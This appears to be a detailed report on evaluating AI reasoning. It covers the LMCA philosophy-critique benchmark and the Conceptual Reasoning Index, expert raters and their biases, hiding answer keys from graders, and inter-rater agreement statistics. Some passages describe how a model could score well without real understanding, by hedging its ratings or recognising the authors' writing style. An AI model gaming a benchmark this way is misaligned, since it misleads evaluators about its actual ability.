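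Two experts both rated another critique of approval voting 0.35 overall, though they disagreed about its centrality and strength. One gave it 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and the other gave it 0.34 and 0.94. Multiplying centrality by strength gives 0.34 for the first expert and 0.32 for the second.

Bad objections don't lower the product, a weakness it shares with clinical rubrics that only add points. A critique with nine bad objections and one good one gets the same product as a critique with only the good one. Bad objections don't count as dead weight, which covers only text that makes no real attempt at an argument. They do lower correctness, and they can lower the overall rating. Under the rubric, a perfect refutation in a rambling text full of errors might get only 0.5 overall.

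### Comparing a model's ratings with the experts'

Scoring a model by how far its ratings are from the experts' can reward it for avoiding extreme ratings. Cooper and colleagues imagine critiques that experts rate either 0 or 1 and a model that judges 80% of them correctly. If the model answers 0 or 1, its average squared error is 0.20. It can cut this to 0.16 by answering 0.17 or 0.83 instead, without understanding the arguments any better. In 2025, only a few leading models had a lower squared error on the overall rating than a program that always gave the dataset's average rating, just over 0.3.

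The team therefore also scores models on whether they rank critiques of the same position in the right order. The measure is called the weighted pairwise ranking error. Take two critiques, *i* and *j*, with expert ratings *r*ᵢ > *r*ⱼ. The loss for the pair is:

- 0 if the model also rates *i* higher
- (*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ) ÷ 2 if the model rates them equally
- *r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ if the model rates *j* higher

The losses are averaged over all pairs for each position, then over all positions. Suppose an expert gives three critiques, A, B and C, overall ratings of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and a model gives them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2.

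| Pair | Expert's ratings | Model's ratings | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 > 0.5 | 0.6 < 0.7 | 0.4 |
| A and C | 0.9 > 0.1 | 0.6 > 0.2 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.5 > 0.1 | 0.7 > 0.2 | 0 |

The error for this position is 0.4 ÷ 3, or about 0.13. If the expert had rated A and B 0.52 and 0.50, the same mistake would have counted for only 0.02, which is sensible because such a small gap may be noise.

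An error of 0.13 is hard to interpret by itself. A model that got all three pairs backwards would have an error of (0.4 + 0.8 + 0.4) ÷ 3 = 0.53, and random guessing would average half of that. Both figures would be lower if the critiques were closer in quality. The measure also excludes every position with only one critique, which was 163 of the 442 positions in 2025.

The second measure uses all seven ratings. Half of the loss is the difference between the model's and the expert's overall ratings. The rest comes from differences in the other ratings:

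*loss* = 0.5 *overall* + 0.2 (*centrality* × *strength*) + 0.1 *clarity* + 0.1 *correctness* + 0.05 *dead weight* + 0.05 *single issue*

If the expert rates the clarity below 0.5, only clarity and the overall rating count, because ratings of an incomprehensible text mean little.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, rated the critique of premise 1 at 0.9 overall, with a strength of 0.9 and a correctness of 1. Emery Cooper, the main rater, gave all three a 0. The other ratings matched, so the loss was 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73. The researchers describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion without thinking much.

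### Model scores and the Conceptual Reasoning Index

In the 2025 paper, GPT-5 had the lowest ranking error at 0.080, followed by OpenAI's o3-pro at 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.090. Random ratings scored 0.173, and two small models, GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, did no better. These results are now out of date. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a 2026 follow-up, reports an error of 0.050 for Claude Opus 4.8, though on a different selection of critiques.

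In 2025, switching on a model's "thinking" mode made little difference to how well it judged critiques, and sometimes made its judgments worse. The researchers guessed that developers had trained this mode mostly on mathematics and programming and that the skill did not carry over. The result may also be out of date, because in the follow-up Opus 4.8 did better when it reasoned in writing than when it rated straight away (0.050 against 0.065).

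The dataset has also grown, from 951 rated critiques in September 2025 to 1,461 in August 2026. These critiques address 560 positions and have 2,140 expert ratings in total. According to Epoch AI, the current LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A model whose ratings were all 0.2 too high would get the same score as if they were accurate, because correlation measures only whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. For the three critiques A, B and C, the correlation is 0.76, which would give a score of 76.

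*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes an index made up of LMCA, weighted at 60%, and two other tests, weighted at 20% each.

ACCoRD tests whether a model's opinions are consistent with one another. For example, a model shouldn't give a higher probability to *A* and *B* both being true than to *A* being true. ACCoRD uses 567 such constraints, which the team checked by hand. A model can pass without reasoning well, since giving 50% for both probabilities would satisfy the constraint in this example.

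The third test, DTBench, covers decisions in which other agents can predict what the model will do or are near copies of it. Its 407 multiple-choice questions have objectively correct answers, such as what a given theory implies. According to Epoch AI, another 130 questions measure a model's attitudes, including what it recommends in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a choice that someone has already predicted. Experts disagree about that puzzle, so these questions do not count towards the index.

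Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index on August 10, 2026, at 73.6 ± 2.1 out of 100. A score of 0 corresponds to random guessing. The highest achievable score is below 100 because the experts' ratings are noisy. Cooper and colleagues used the level of agreement among the experts to estimate that even a model with the best possible judgement would score only about 85 on LMCA. With full marks on the other two tests, that model would score about 91 on the index (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100).

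Scores on the index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. The best models are close to the maximum on DTBench, where Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the questions right. The researchers loosely estimated in August that LMCA would stop distinguishing between the best models after about another year.

### One person's judgement

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. There are only 2,140 ratings, so at least 782 critiques, more than half, have a single rating. For those critiques, the "average of the experts" is one person's opinion, nearly always Cooper's. The rest of the index does little to offset this reliance on her, because Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the DTBench questions and Cooper checked them.

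One critique in the dataset shows how much the choice of rater can matter. It argues against the position that poverty doesn't make people less free because only interference by others can do that. The critic compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and finds it odd to say that only the second person is unfree to walk. Cooper rated this critique 0.35 overall, while three colleagues gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. They discussed it and still disagreed about how compelling the comparison was. If only Cooper had rated it, a model that answered 0.70 would have looked wrong.

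The team's main reply is that other experts rated several hundred of the same critiques and agreed with Cooper more closely than the models did. When ratings differ widely, the experts discuss them and may revise their own, but the dataset keeps the original ratings. Cooper also rechecked the ratings on which she differed most from the best automated graders. This can catch careless mistakes, but not mistakes that she and the models both make, and revising ratings only where the models disagree could shift the standard towards the models' ratings.

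The estimated ceiling of 85 allows for random differences between these experts. It can't allow for a bias that they all share.

### A small circle of raters

Four people supplied 95% of the ratings in the 2025 version, and by August 2026 all four worked at Redwood Research. Some of the arguments they rated are about decision theory and AI risk, which they also work on. Close agreement among these raters doesn't show that other philosophers would agree with them.

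Some ratings depend on what the expert already knows. One position compares choosing a deaf embryo during fertility treatment with deafening a newborn baby. The critic replies that choosing the embryo is bad for nobody, because the deaf child would not otherwise have existed. This reply relies on a "person-affecting" view, roughly that an act can't be wrong if it is bad for nobody. Many people find the reply convincing at first, but philosophers have raised serious objections to such views. The LMCA experts tried to weigh the critique's initial appeal against those objections, and did not always agree on how much weight to give each. Someone trained in another tradition would know different objections and might find others decisive.

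Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. In their defence, they report that experts with opposite views about a critique's conclusion still came to agree closely on its strength. Their approach predicts this, but a case from one group is limited evidence.

*A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a study by Yibo Meng and colleagues that gives a reason to seek raters from outside the LMCA team. Sixteen philosophy scholars judged anonymised answers to philosophical questions and gave interviews over three years. As they became more familiar with AI, they increasingly recognised its formal competence but became stricter about what counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. The study is small and did not use the LMCA rubric, but it suggests that academic philosophers may look for something that the rubric's seven dimensions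 mostly leave out, and that their standards can change during a study. Academic philosophers could rate the 50 or so critiques that the LMCA team used to check its own agreement, which would be a fairly easy way to test whether people outside the team give similar ratings.

### Style as a clue to quality

The experts do not see who wrote a critique, but they can often guess when a model did. In the 2025 version, models wrote 478 of the 951 critiques, and these were disproportionately weak. Long critiques by the team were almost always strong. The researchers warn that a model could therefore do fairly well by recognising the team's writing style without following the arguments.

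The follow-up study tested this while training a small model, Qwen 3.6-27B, on the experts' ratings. Before training, style did seem to mislead the model, though in the opposite direction. Among critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, Qwen rated 29% of the model-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones at 0.9 or higher. Some of that gap may come from the dataset, because the team deliberately included model-written critiques that automated graders had overrated.

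The researchers then had the critiques reworded. The model's ratings hardly changed, either before or after training, and the benefit of training remained. Translating the critiques into Mandarin gave noisier results, but most kept a similar rating. This is good evidence that the model wasn't just recognising particular phrases, though it could still have relied on features that rewording doesn't change, such as length or the order of the points.

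Rewording also can't reveal a bias in the experts' own ratings. If Cooper marked a critique down partly because it sounded like a chatbot, a model that learned to do the same would get a better score. To test for this bias, someone would have to rewrite model-written critiques in a human style, or human-written ones in a chatbot's style, and give them to experts who had not seen the originals.

### Judging arguments and producing them

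The index measures only how well models judge arguments, and a model, like a person, may be a good critic but have few ideas of its own. Cooper and colleagues hope to add a writing test, in which a model would write a new critique of a position from the dataset. A second model would rate this critique using the rubric, with the experts' ratings of existing critiques of the same position as examples. They say the second model's ratings are fairly accurate. But if both models are prone to the same mistake, such as the one about premise 1, the second might rate the critique highly because of it.

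Such a test would still cover only criticism. Working out a new theory, or deciding what to believe after hearing twenty objections of varying strength, takes other skills. The researchers assume that judging arguments helps people reach better conclusions, and point out that people normally reach conclusions this way. The assumption is plausible, but the index does not test it.

The LMCA score also leaves out the reasoning behind a model's ratings, because it compares only the final numbers with the expert's. When Claude Opus 4 rated the critique of premise 1, it explained its rating in several paragraphs, where an expert could have found the first false step. A model that gave the critique 0 for being too short would get full credit for its overall rating.

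## Choosing and briefing senior experts, and hiding the answer from them

Senior experts, meaning raters with long experience in a question's field, are harder to recruit than students or crowd workers. Evaluators who recruit them assume that senior experts judge reasoning better. Some evidence supports this, but the advantage is modest and depends on the subject.

### What experts notice that novices miss

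*Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2023) compared experts with novices. The study used 279 short arguments that teams of volunteers had written while solving problems in logic, probability, reading comprehension and similar subjects. Raters saw a problem and two arguments about it, and chose the argument that better justified its answer. The researchers did not tell them which answer was more accurate.

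In the first study, 218 crowd workers chose the argument for the more accurate answer 62.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In the second, six experts did so 74.4% of the time. The experts rated only nine of the problems, mostly those closest to their training, so the two figures aren't quite comparable. On the arguments that both groups rated, the experts scored 76% and the crowd workers 66%.

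None of the six was very senior. Five were postdoctoral researchers and one was a PhD student, and all had taught and marked logic. The study therefore shows what training adds, but not whether people with thirty years of practice do better than people with three.

Training did not help on every problem. In one, groups A and B have 100 members each, and 20% of A and 60% of B have a flying licence. Someone picked at random from the 200 has no licence, and the task is to find the probability that this person belongs to A. Eighty members of A and 40 of B have no licence, so the answer is 80/120, or 67%. One team counted people this way and got it right. Another team quoted Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for such questions, but put in the figures for people who do have a licence and got 25%. Its argument looks more learned than the first team's, even though it is wrong. On this problem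 the experts chose the more accurate answer only 44% of the time, and the crowd workers 52%. Very few teams had solved it, so raters often had to choose between two wrong answers.

The experts may also have judged more than the quality of the reasoning. Someone who can solve a logic puzzle can pick the argument with the right answer without comparing the two justifications. Length was another clue, since an argument's accuracy had a correlation of 0.27 with its word count, compared with 0.41 with how often experts preferred it and 0.34 with how often crowd workers did.

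### When experience improves judgement

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 article by Kahneman and Klein, identifies two conditions under which long practice makes people better judges. The work must be regular enough for reliable cues to exist, and people must have the chance to learn those cues, which requires good feedback. A nurse on a ward for newborns can learn to recognise an infection early because there are real signs and a blood test soon confirms or refutes the suspicion. A political forecaster can't learn in the same way, because events decades ahead are too complex to predict.

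Kahneman and Klein cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which found real expertise among mathematicians, physicists, chess masters, accountants and livestock judges. It found poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. Physicians, nurses and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some of their tasks and bad at others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule. They also warn that people can feel equally sure of a judgement whether or not they have the skill to make it, so a rater's confidence is a poor guide to their skill.

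People with more years in a job sometimes perform worse. *Systematic review* (2005) collected research on doctors' experience and the quality of their care, and found that doctors who had practised longer often did worse. Only 2% of the studies found that they did better on every outcome. This is probably partly because medicine changes after doctors qualify. A senior doctor may recognise a rare disease at once and still mark down an AI's reasoning for following a newer treatment guideline.

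Experience may make people harder to sway. In *Impact of a structured case report on self-reported responses*, a randomised survey of doctors, reading a case report changed what junior doctors said they would do in an emergency. Among doctors with more than 15 years' experience, none of 25 comparisons showed a significant change. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and being hard to sway helps only if the first opinion was right.

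On this evidence, seniority should help most in fields like mathematics and physics, where someone eventually finds the error in a bad derivation. It should help less with treatment plans, because clinicians may never learn how the alternatives would have worked. Scoring AI traces is also a new task for nearly everyone, and experts get no feedback on it unless the evaluators provide some.

### Preparing the raters

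Evaluators first need to match each rater to a subfield, since a physicist who works on lasers may not notice a false claim about string theory. A short test is a better guide to expertise than a job title. Zheng and colleagues made their mathematics raters pass an exam, and evaluators in other fields could give candidates a few traces with known errors and ask them to find the errors.

Next, the raters need to see the rules applied. In Yeadon and colleagues' study, physicists labelled solutions to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Before they started, the lead author marked nine traces as worked examples and recorded a training video. Six raters then independently marked 18 other traces in a pilot. The team kept the pilot questions out of the main study so that nobody would rate a trace the group had already discussed.

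A pilot is useful only if the team is willing to change the rubric afterwards. After this one, the team settled the rule on exploration. It also dropped the error types, because raters chose one of the same two about three-quarters of the time. Raters agreed well enough on only two questions, whether the answer is right and where the first false step is, so the team kept only those.

This preparation mattered because nearly every trace in the main study had only one physicist reader. The physicists returned 204 labels for 198 traces, including some that the team later excluded. If a reader had misunderstood a rule, there was usually no second physicist to notice, although the study's separate set of AI labels gave some protection.

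Finally, evaluators should shuffle the traces and hide where they came from. A mediocre trace may look good after a terrible one, and raters get tired, so a fixed order could favour one model. Marcoci and colleagues drew their pairs at random and did not tell raters how large a team had written each argument. Hiding a model's style is harder than removing its name. The experts who rated philosophical critiques for Cooper and colleagues could often guess that a model had written one. Mixing in some solutions written by people would at least stop raters from assuming that every text comes from a machine.

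### How the layout affects checking

Raters' preferences are a poor guide to how a trace should be laid out. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people the same problems with the reasoning in six formats. GPT-5 wrote the solutions, which covered school arithmetic, factual questions and logic puzzles. The researchers planted one error in some of the solutions and asked participants to find the faulty step, if there was one.

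| Format | What the reader sees | Chosen as favourite | False alarms on correct traces | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-and-Solve | A plan, then the plan carried out | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Plain steps | One step after another | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Least-to-Most | Smaller problems solved in order | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Buffer of Thoughts | A general template, then its use on the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
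| Direct answer | An answer without worked steps | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Self-consistency | The majority solution from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |

Plan-and-Solve was the most popular format, but participants found barely more than half of the errors in it. With plain steps, they found nearly all of the errors and raised the fewest false alarms, and they rated this format the easiest to understand. When asked which format best helped them evaluate reasoning critically, the largest group chose Least-to-Most, which had the most false alarms.

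The false-alarm rates are uncertain because each participant checked each format only once, giving at most 50 judgements per format, split between correct and faulty traces. A rate of 7.7% could be 2 false alarms in 26, and 19.2% could be 5 in 26. The gap in errors located, 95.5% versus 57.1%, is more convincing, but the formats did not contain quite the same mix of errors, because the researchers planted errors in the factual questions for only two formats. The participants were also volunteers from university classes, and a specialist might make better use of a plan.

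Layout seems to matter less for understanding the main argument. In *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), 18 graduate students answered questions about reasoning laid out as a debate, a set of votes or a graph. They got 79% right with the debate and 82% with each of the other two. But understanding an argument is easier than finding its flaw, and a layout that helps with one may not help with the other. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites a study in which highlighting parts of a trace helped people recognise correct answers but could also make wrong ones persuasive.

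Plain numbered steps are therefore a sensible default when raters are looking for errors. Evaluators who want another layout can test it in the pilot by planting a few errors and counting how many the raters find.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Outcome bias means judging a decision or an argument by how it turned out instead of by how it was made. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave students descriptions of decisions whose risks were fully known. In one, a 55-year-old man has chest pain. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His doctor decides to operate. The students rated the quality of the thinking from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the doctor had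 known the same things and made the same choice in both cases.

The effect also appeared in simple gambles. Students rated a man's decision to take an 80% chance of $300 instead of a certain $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, they gave the decision 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The researchers had told them that a fair roulette wheel determined the result and that the man had no information they lacked.

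Telling people to ignore the outcome may not be enough. Baron and Hershey asked eight students in the first experiment whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. Four of the eight believed they had ignored outcomes, but all four had given higher average ratings to the decisions that turned out well.

Professional experience doesn't remove the bias either. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to review 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points. PSNet, a US government website on patient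 safety, advises against telling reviewers the outcome when they classify diagnostic mistakes.

An experiment with journal reviewers is closer to the task of checking a trace. Emerson and colleagues wrote two versions of a medical paper that differed only in whether the treatment worked, and planted errors in both. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) reports that 210 reviewers for two journals took part. A positive result seems to have made them less careful. They found an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the version with no effect, according to Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions*. They also scored the methods section higher in the positive version (8.24 against 7.53), although the text was the same.

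These findings apply more directly to medical diagnoses than to physics derivations. A doctor who reasons well from incomplete evidence can still reach the wrong diagnosis, so a rater who marks down the reasoning for that alone is biased. In a physics derivation, a wrong answer means that there is a false step, so a rater who learns that the answer is wrong has good reason to look harder for an error. The main danger in physics is that a rater who learns that the answer is right will stop looking for errors.

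### What happens when the answer is swapped

Yeadon and colleagues tested this with automated graders, models that score traces in place of a human rater. Eight models looked for the first false step in each of the 237 physics solutions, both with and without access to the correct answer. The instructions that came with the answer included a warning that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step.

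Among solutions with a wrong answer, the share in which graders reported an error rose by 29.9 percentage points when they knew the correct answer. Among the 24 solutions with a right answer but a false step, that share fell from about 52% to 44%, a drop that could be chance.

This suggests that the graders were largely comparing answers. A program that flagged every solution with a wrong answer, without reading any of the steps, would catch 83 of the 107 faulty solutions (77.6%) and pass all 130 sound ones (100%). The average of those two rates is 88.8%. The eight graders averaged 79.6% on the same measure when they had the correct answer.

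The researchers then took 82 solutions with wrong answers, left them unchanged, and told seven of the graders that those answers were known to be correct. The share of solutions flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than when the graders had the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a grader with no answer had identified the exact first false step. The same grader passed the solution as sound in 98 of those cases when given the false answer, compared with two when given the true one.

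Better graders were misled just as easily. Without an answer, Fable 5 was the most accurate grader and flagged 83% of the faulty solutions, but it flagged only 19% when it had the false answer.

The reverse swap also misled the graders. The researchers took 50 sound solutions and gave the graders a wrong answer that another model had produced for the same question. The share of solutions flagged rose by 58.0 percentage points. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, the grader blamed a step in the middle of the solution rather than the conclusion, in effect inventing an error in correct reasoning to explain why the answers differed.

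A grader can reasonably trust an answer described as correct, since a reliable answer key is good evidence. But some of the official answers to these exam questions were wrong, and a grader given one of those would tend to approve solutions with the same mistake and find fault with correct ones.

The experiment tested only models, but the findings on anaesthesiologists and journal reviewers give some reason to expect a similar, though perhaps smaller, effect in human experts. Hiding the key doesn't protect an expert who solves the problem incorrectly, because that expert will also compare the trace with a wrong answer.

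### The case for showing the answer

The main objection to hiding the answer is that raters will miss real errors. The graders in the physics study flagged 83.6% of faulty solutions when they had the answer and 61.9% when they didn't. With the answer, they also wrongly flagged fewer sound solutions, 24.3% instead of 34.5%.

Only some of this comes from comparing answers. The graders named the exact first false step in 26.1% of faulty solutions without the answer and 37.9% with it. Part of that gain is luck, because a grader that flags more solutions will hit the right step by chance more often. After a correction for chance, the score still rose from 0.20 to 0.31, where 1 is perfect. Knowing the answer seems to help a grader find where a derivation went wrong, but it can also make the grader look too late in the derivation. The graders flagged a step after the first false one in 34.7% of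 faulty solutions with the answer, compared with 20.9% without it, as you would expect if they worked backwards from the conclusion.

Human raters sometimes need help too, so Zheng and colleagues gave theirs reference solutions. But a rater who can't follow the problem will miss a false step even with an answer key.

Hiding more than the answer doesn't look promising. Yeadon and colleagues also showed the graders one step at a time, with the rest of the solution hidden, and the graders found the exact first false step in only 19.6% of faulty solutions. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because judging every step separately gives a grader many more chances to mark a correct step as false.

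### Rating in two passes

Evaluators can get much of the benefit of both hiding and showing the answer by asking each expert for two verdicts. In the first pass, the expert sees the question and the reasoning trace, and records the first false step and why it is false. In the second, the expert receives the correct answer and may revise the verdict, and the evaluators keep both versions.

The graders in the physics study located errors best under this procedure, naming the exact step in 41.8% of faulty solutions. Their accuracy in telling faulty solutions from sound ones was 78.3%, slightly below the 79.6% they reached when they had the answer from the start, because they marked more sound solutions as faulty.

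The second pass caught wrong answers much more often than false steps. When the graders had passed a solution with a wrong answer, they flagged it 93.8% of the time after seeing the correct one, but they flagged a 'passed' solution with a right answer and a false step only 18.0% of the time.

Seeing the answer also led graders to withdraw flags. To measure the answer's effect, the researchers compared this with a second pass in which they only invited graders to think again. Showing the answer raised the withdrawal rate by 41.4 points on sound solutions, which corrected false alarms. It also raised the rate by 18.9 points on solutions with a right answer but a real error, which led graders to withdraw some correct flags.

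For this reason, the second verdict should not simply replace the first. The second is usually better when the trace's answer is wrong, because the expert now knows there is an error to find, but the first deserves more weight when the answer is right. An expert who wants to withdraw a flag could be required to explain why the disputed claim is true, since a correct answer doesn't show that it is. If the two verdicts differ and the explanation is weak, another expert can read the trace without seeing either verdict.

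Human experts may not revise their verdicts the way models do. A professor who has put a judgement in writing may be reluctant to take it back, which would preserve both correct findings and false alarms. A pilot could measure this by giving raters a few sound traces and a few with known errors, and counting how often they change their verdicts on each kind.

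## How far expert raters agree

An expert's rating of a reasoning trace is of little use if another expert would rate it differently. Evaluators check for agreement by having two or more experts rate the same traces independently. Several statistics can measure this agreement, and the same ratings may look excellent on one and mediocre on another.

### Percentage agreement, kappa and intraclass correlation

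Percentage agreement is the share of traces that two raters score the same way. Suppose experts A and B each check 100 traces for a false step.

| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| A passes | 7 | 75 | 82 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

They agree on 85 traces. But both experts pass most traces, so they would often agree without reading anything. If A flagged a random 18% and B a random 17%, both would flag 0.18 × 0.17 = 3.1% of the traces and both would pass 0.82 × 0.83 = 68.1%, which makes 71.1% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the raters cover:

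*kappa* = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) ÷ (1 − *chance agreement*) = (0.85 − 0.711) ÷ (1 − 0.711) = 0.48

The lower figure makes sense, because at least one expert flagged 25 of the traces and both flagged only 10 of those.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. Weighted kappa treats a near miss, such as "good" against "acceptable", as less serious than "good" against "poor". Krippendorff's alpha also works with numerical scales and missing ratings. All of them are 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative when raters agree less than they would by chance.

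For scores on a scale, such as 0 to 10, researchers often report the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the traces and not from the raters:

*ICC* = *variance between traces* ÷ (*variance between traces* + *variance from raters*)

If the variance in quality between traces is 4 and each rater's errors add another 4, the ICC is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. Some versions of the ICC treat a constant difference between raters, such as one always scoring a point lower than another, as error, while others ignore it. A paper also has to state whether its ICC describes a single rater or the average of several, because the average is more reliable.

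### How a lopsided sample lowers kappa

Suppose A and B still disagree on 15 traces, but both flag 42 and both pass 43. This more balanced sample lowers chance agreement to 50%, so kappa rises from 0.48 to 0.70 even though the experts disagree just as often.

In the first round of reviews of EngTrace's templates, the programs that generate its engineering questions, experts approved templates in 407 of 450 decisions. Two experts gave the same verdict on a template about 93% of the time, but chance alone would produce about 83% agreement. Gull and colleagues therefore report a Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only 0.589. In electrical engineering, all three experts agreed on 27 of the 30 templates, but kappa was 0.365. In civil and industrial engineering, every expert approved every template, so chance agreement was 100% and kappa was undefined because its formula divides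 by zero.

Gull and colleagues therefore also report Gwet's AC1, which was 0.914. AC1 instead estimates chance agreement as 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of all verdicts that are approvals. For these templates, that is only about 17%.

AC1 has the opposite weakness. Suppose two experts each flag 5 traces out of 100 and never flag the same one. They agree on the other 90 traces, so AC1 is 0.89. Kappa is −0.05, which is a better description if the aim is to find the faulty traces. For EngTrace, the planted errors are stronger evidence than either statistic, because every expert rejected every template that contained one. For other studies, a table of counts like the one for A and B lets readers calculate whichever statistic they prefer.

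The same effect appears in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), in which ten physicians judged answers from five AI models. Pairs of physicians agreed on 84.1% of the answers on average, with a kappa of 0.612. The gap between percent agreement and kappa was widest for two small models that got 13.6% and 16.6% of their answers right.

### Agreement on answers, steps and overall quality

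In the pilot for the physics study, six raters checked 18 traces. They nearly always agreed on whether the answer was right, and usually on whether the trace contained an error, but they agreed on which step contained the first error less than half the time (0.434). Counting choices one step apart as agreement raises this figure to 0.643, so some of the disagreement is about where a mistake begins, for example in a false assumption or in the equation that uses it. In more than a third of the comparisons, the raters' choices were more than one step apart.

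Agreement followed the same order in the main study, where Yeadon and colleagues compared the physicists' labels with those that AI models had produced separately. The two sets agreed on 95.6% of answers and, for 79.3% of traces, on whether there was an error. When both sets included a step, the steps matched 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance.

For EngTrace, 15 experts labelled every step, milestone and final answer in 300 responses, with three experts on each response. Agreement was again highest on answers and lowest on steps.

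Medical studies have used scoring methods ranging from detailed marking keys to ratings of overall quality. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, two experts scored each of 360 responses to short cases in English and Polish out of 24. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three physicians decided whether responses met a rubric's criteria. *ClinicRealm* had five clinicians score, from 1 to 5, the reasoning behind predictions such as whether a patient would die in hospital. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health.

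| What the experts judged | Study | Statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics: is the answer right? | Yeadon and colleagues | Percentage agreement | 0.930 |
| Physics: is there a false step? | Yeadon and colleagues | Percentage agreement | 0.859 |
| Physics: which step is the first false one? | Yeadon and colleagues | Percentage agreement | 0.434 |
| Engineering: final answers | Gull and colleagues | Fleiss' kappa | 0.966 |
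| Engineering: milestones | Gull and colleagues | Fleiss' kappa | 0.880 |
| Engineering: single steps | Gull and colleagues | Fleiss' kappa | 0.781 |
| Medicine: is the answer right? | *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* | Cohen's kappa | 0.612 |
| Medicine: rubric criteria | *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* | Cohen's kappa | 0.810 |
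| Mouth diseases: key features identified | Abou-Bakr and colleagues | Cohen's kappa | 0.912 |
| Mouth diseases: quality of reasoning, three levels | Abou-Bakr and colleagues | Weighted kappa | 0.88 |
| Hospital predictions: quality of reasoning | *ClinicRealm* | Fleiss' kappa | 0.26 to 0.79 |
| Diagnostic cases: 24-point total | *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* | ICC, one rater | 0.972 |
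| Kidney medicine: nine reasoning steps | Yano and colleagues | ICC, average of four raters | 0.36 |
| Mental health: safety and quality | Jafari and colleagues | ICC | 0.087 to 0.295 |

The figures in the last column are not directly comparable. The 0.859 for physics is higher than the 0.781 for engineering steps, but only the engineering figure is corrected for chance agreement. If errors were as common in the pilot as in the main study, where 107 of 237 traces had one, the 0.859 would correspond to a kappa of about 0.72, and the 0.930 for answers to about 0.85.

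The ICC also depends on which responses are scored, because a wide spread in quality raises it. Experts can easily tell very good responses from very bad ones, and the 360 responses in the English and Polish study came from models as different as GPT-5 and the Polish model Bielik. The two experts' totals differed on 125 of the responses, mostly by one or two points. Such differences have little effect on the ICC when scores vary over much of a 24-point scale, but they would give a much lower ICC if all the responses came from equally good models.

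Some high figures are also doubtful. In the study of mouth diseases, the specialists may have credited a model with the key features whenever its diagnosis was right. If so, their kappa of 0.912 mainly shows that both knew the diagnosis. Their kappa for treatment plans was 0.844, with a margin of error from 0.790 to 0.889. Such a narrow margin is hard to explain, because after discussion they judged only 4 of 400 plans inappropriate, and a kappa that depends on so few cases should be very uncertain.

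Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons across studies, since the raters and statistics are the same. In the study with rubric criteria, individual physicians' kappas were 0.64 to 0.81 on whether a response matched the right evidence to the case, but 0.48 to 0.69 on whether it applied that evidence properly. As in physics and engineering, experts agreed less when they had to judge the reasoning more closely.

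### When everyone gives the same score

High agreement can also mean that a criterion is useless. In the physics pilot, about 92% of the coherence ratings were the same, and two raters who each gave that rating 92% of the time at random would agree at least 85% of the time. The raters may well have been right that nearly all the traces were coherent, but Yeadon and colleagues dropped the rating because it could not be used to distinguish between traces. They dropped the error-type labels because of a milder version of the same problem.

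### What discussion changes

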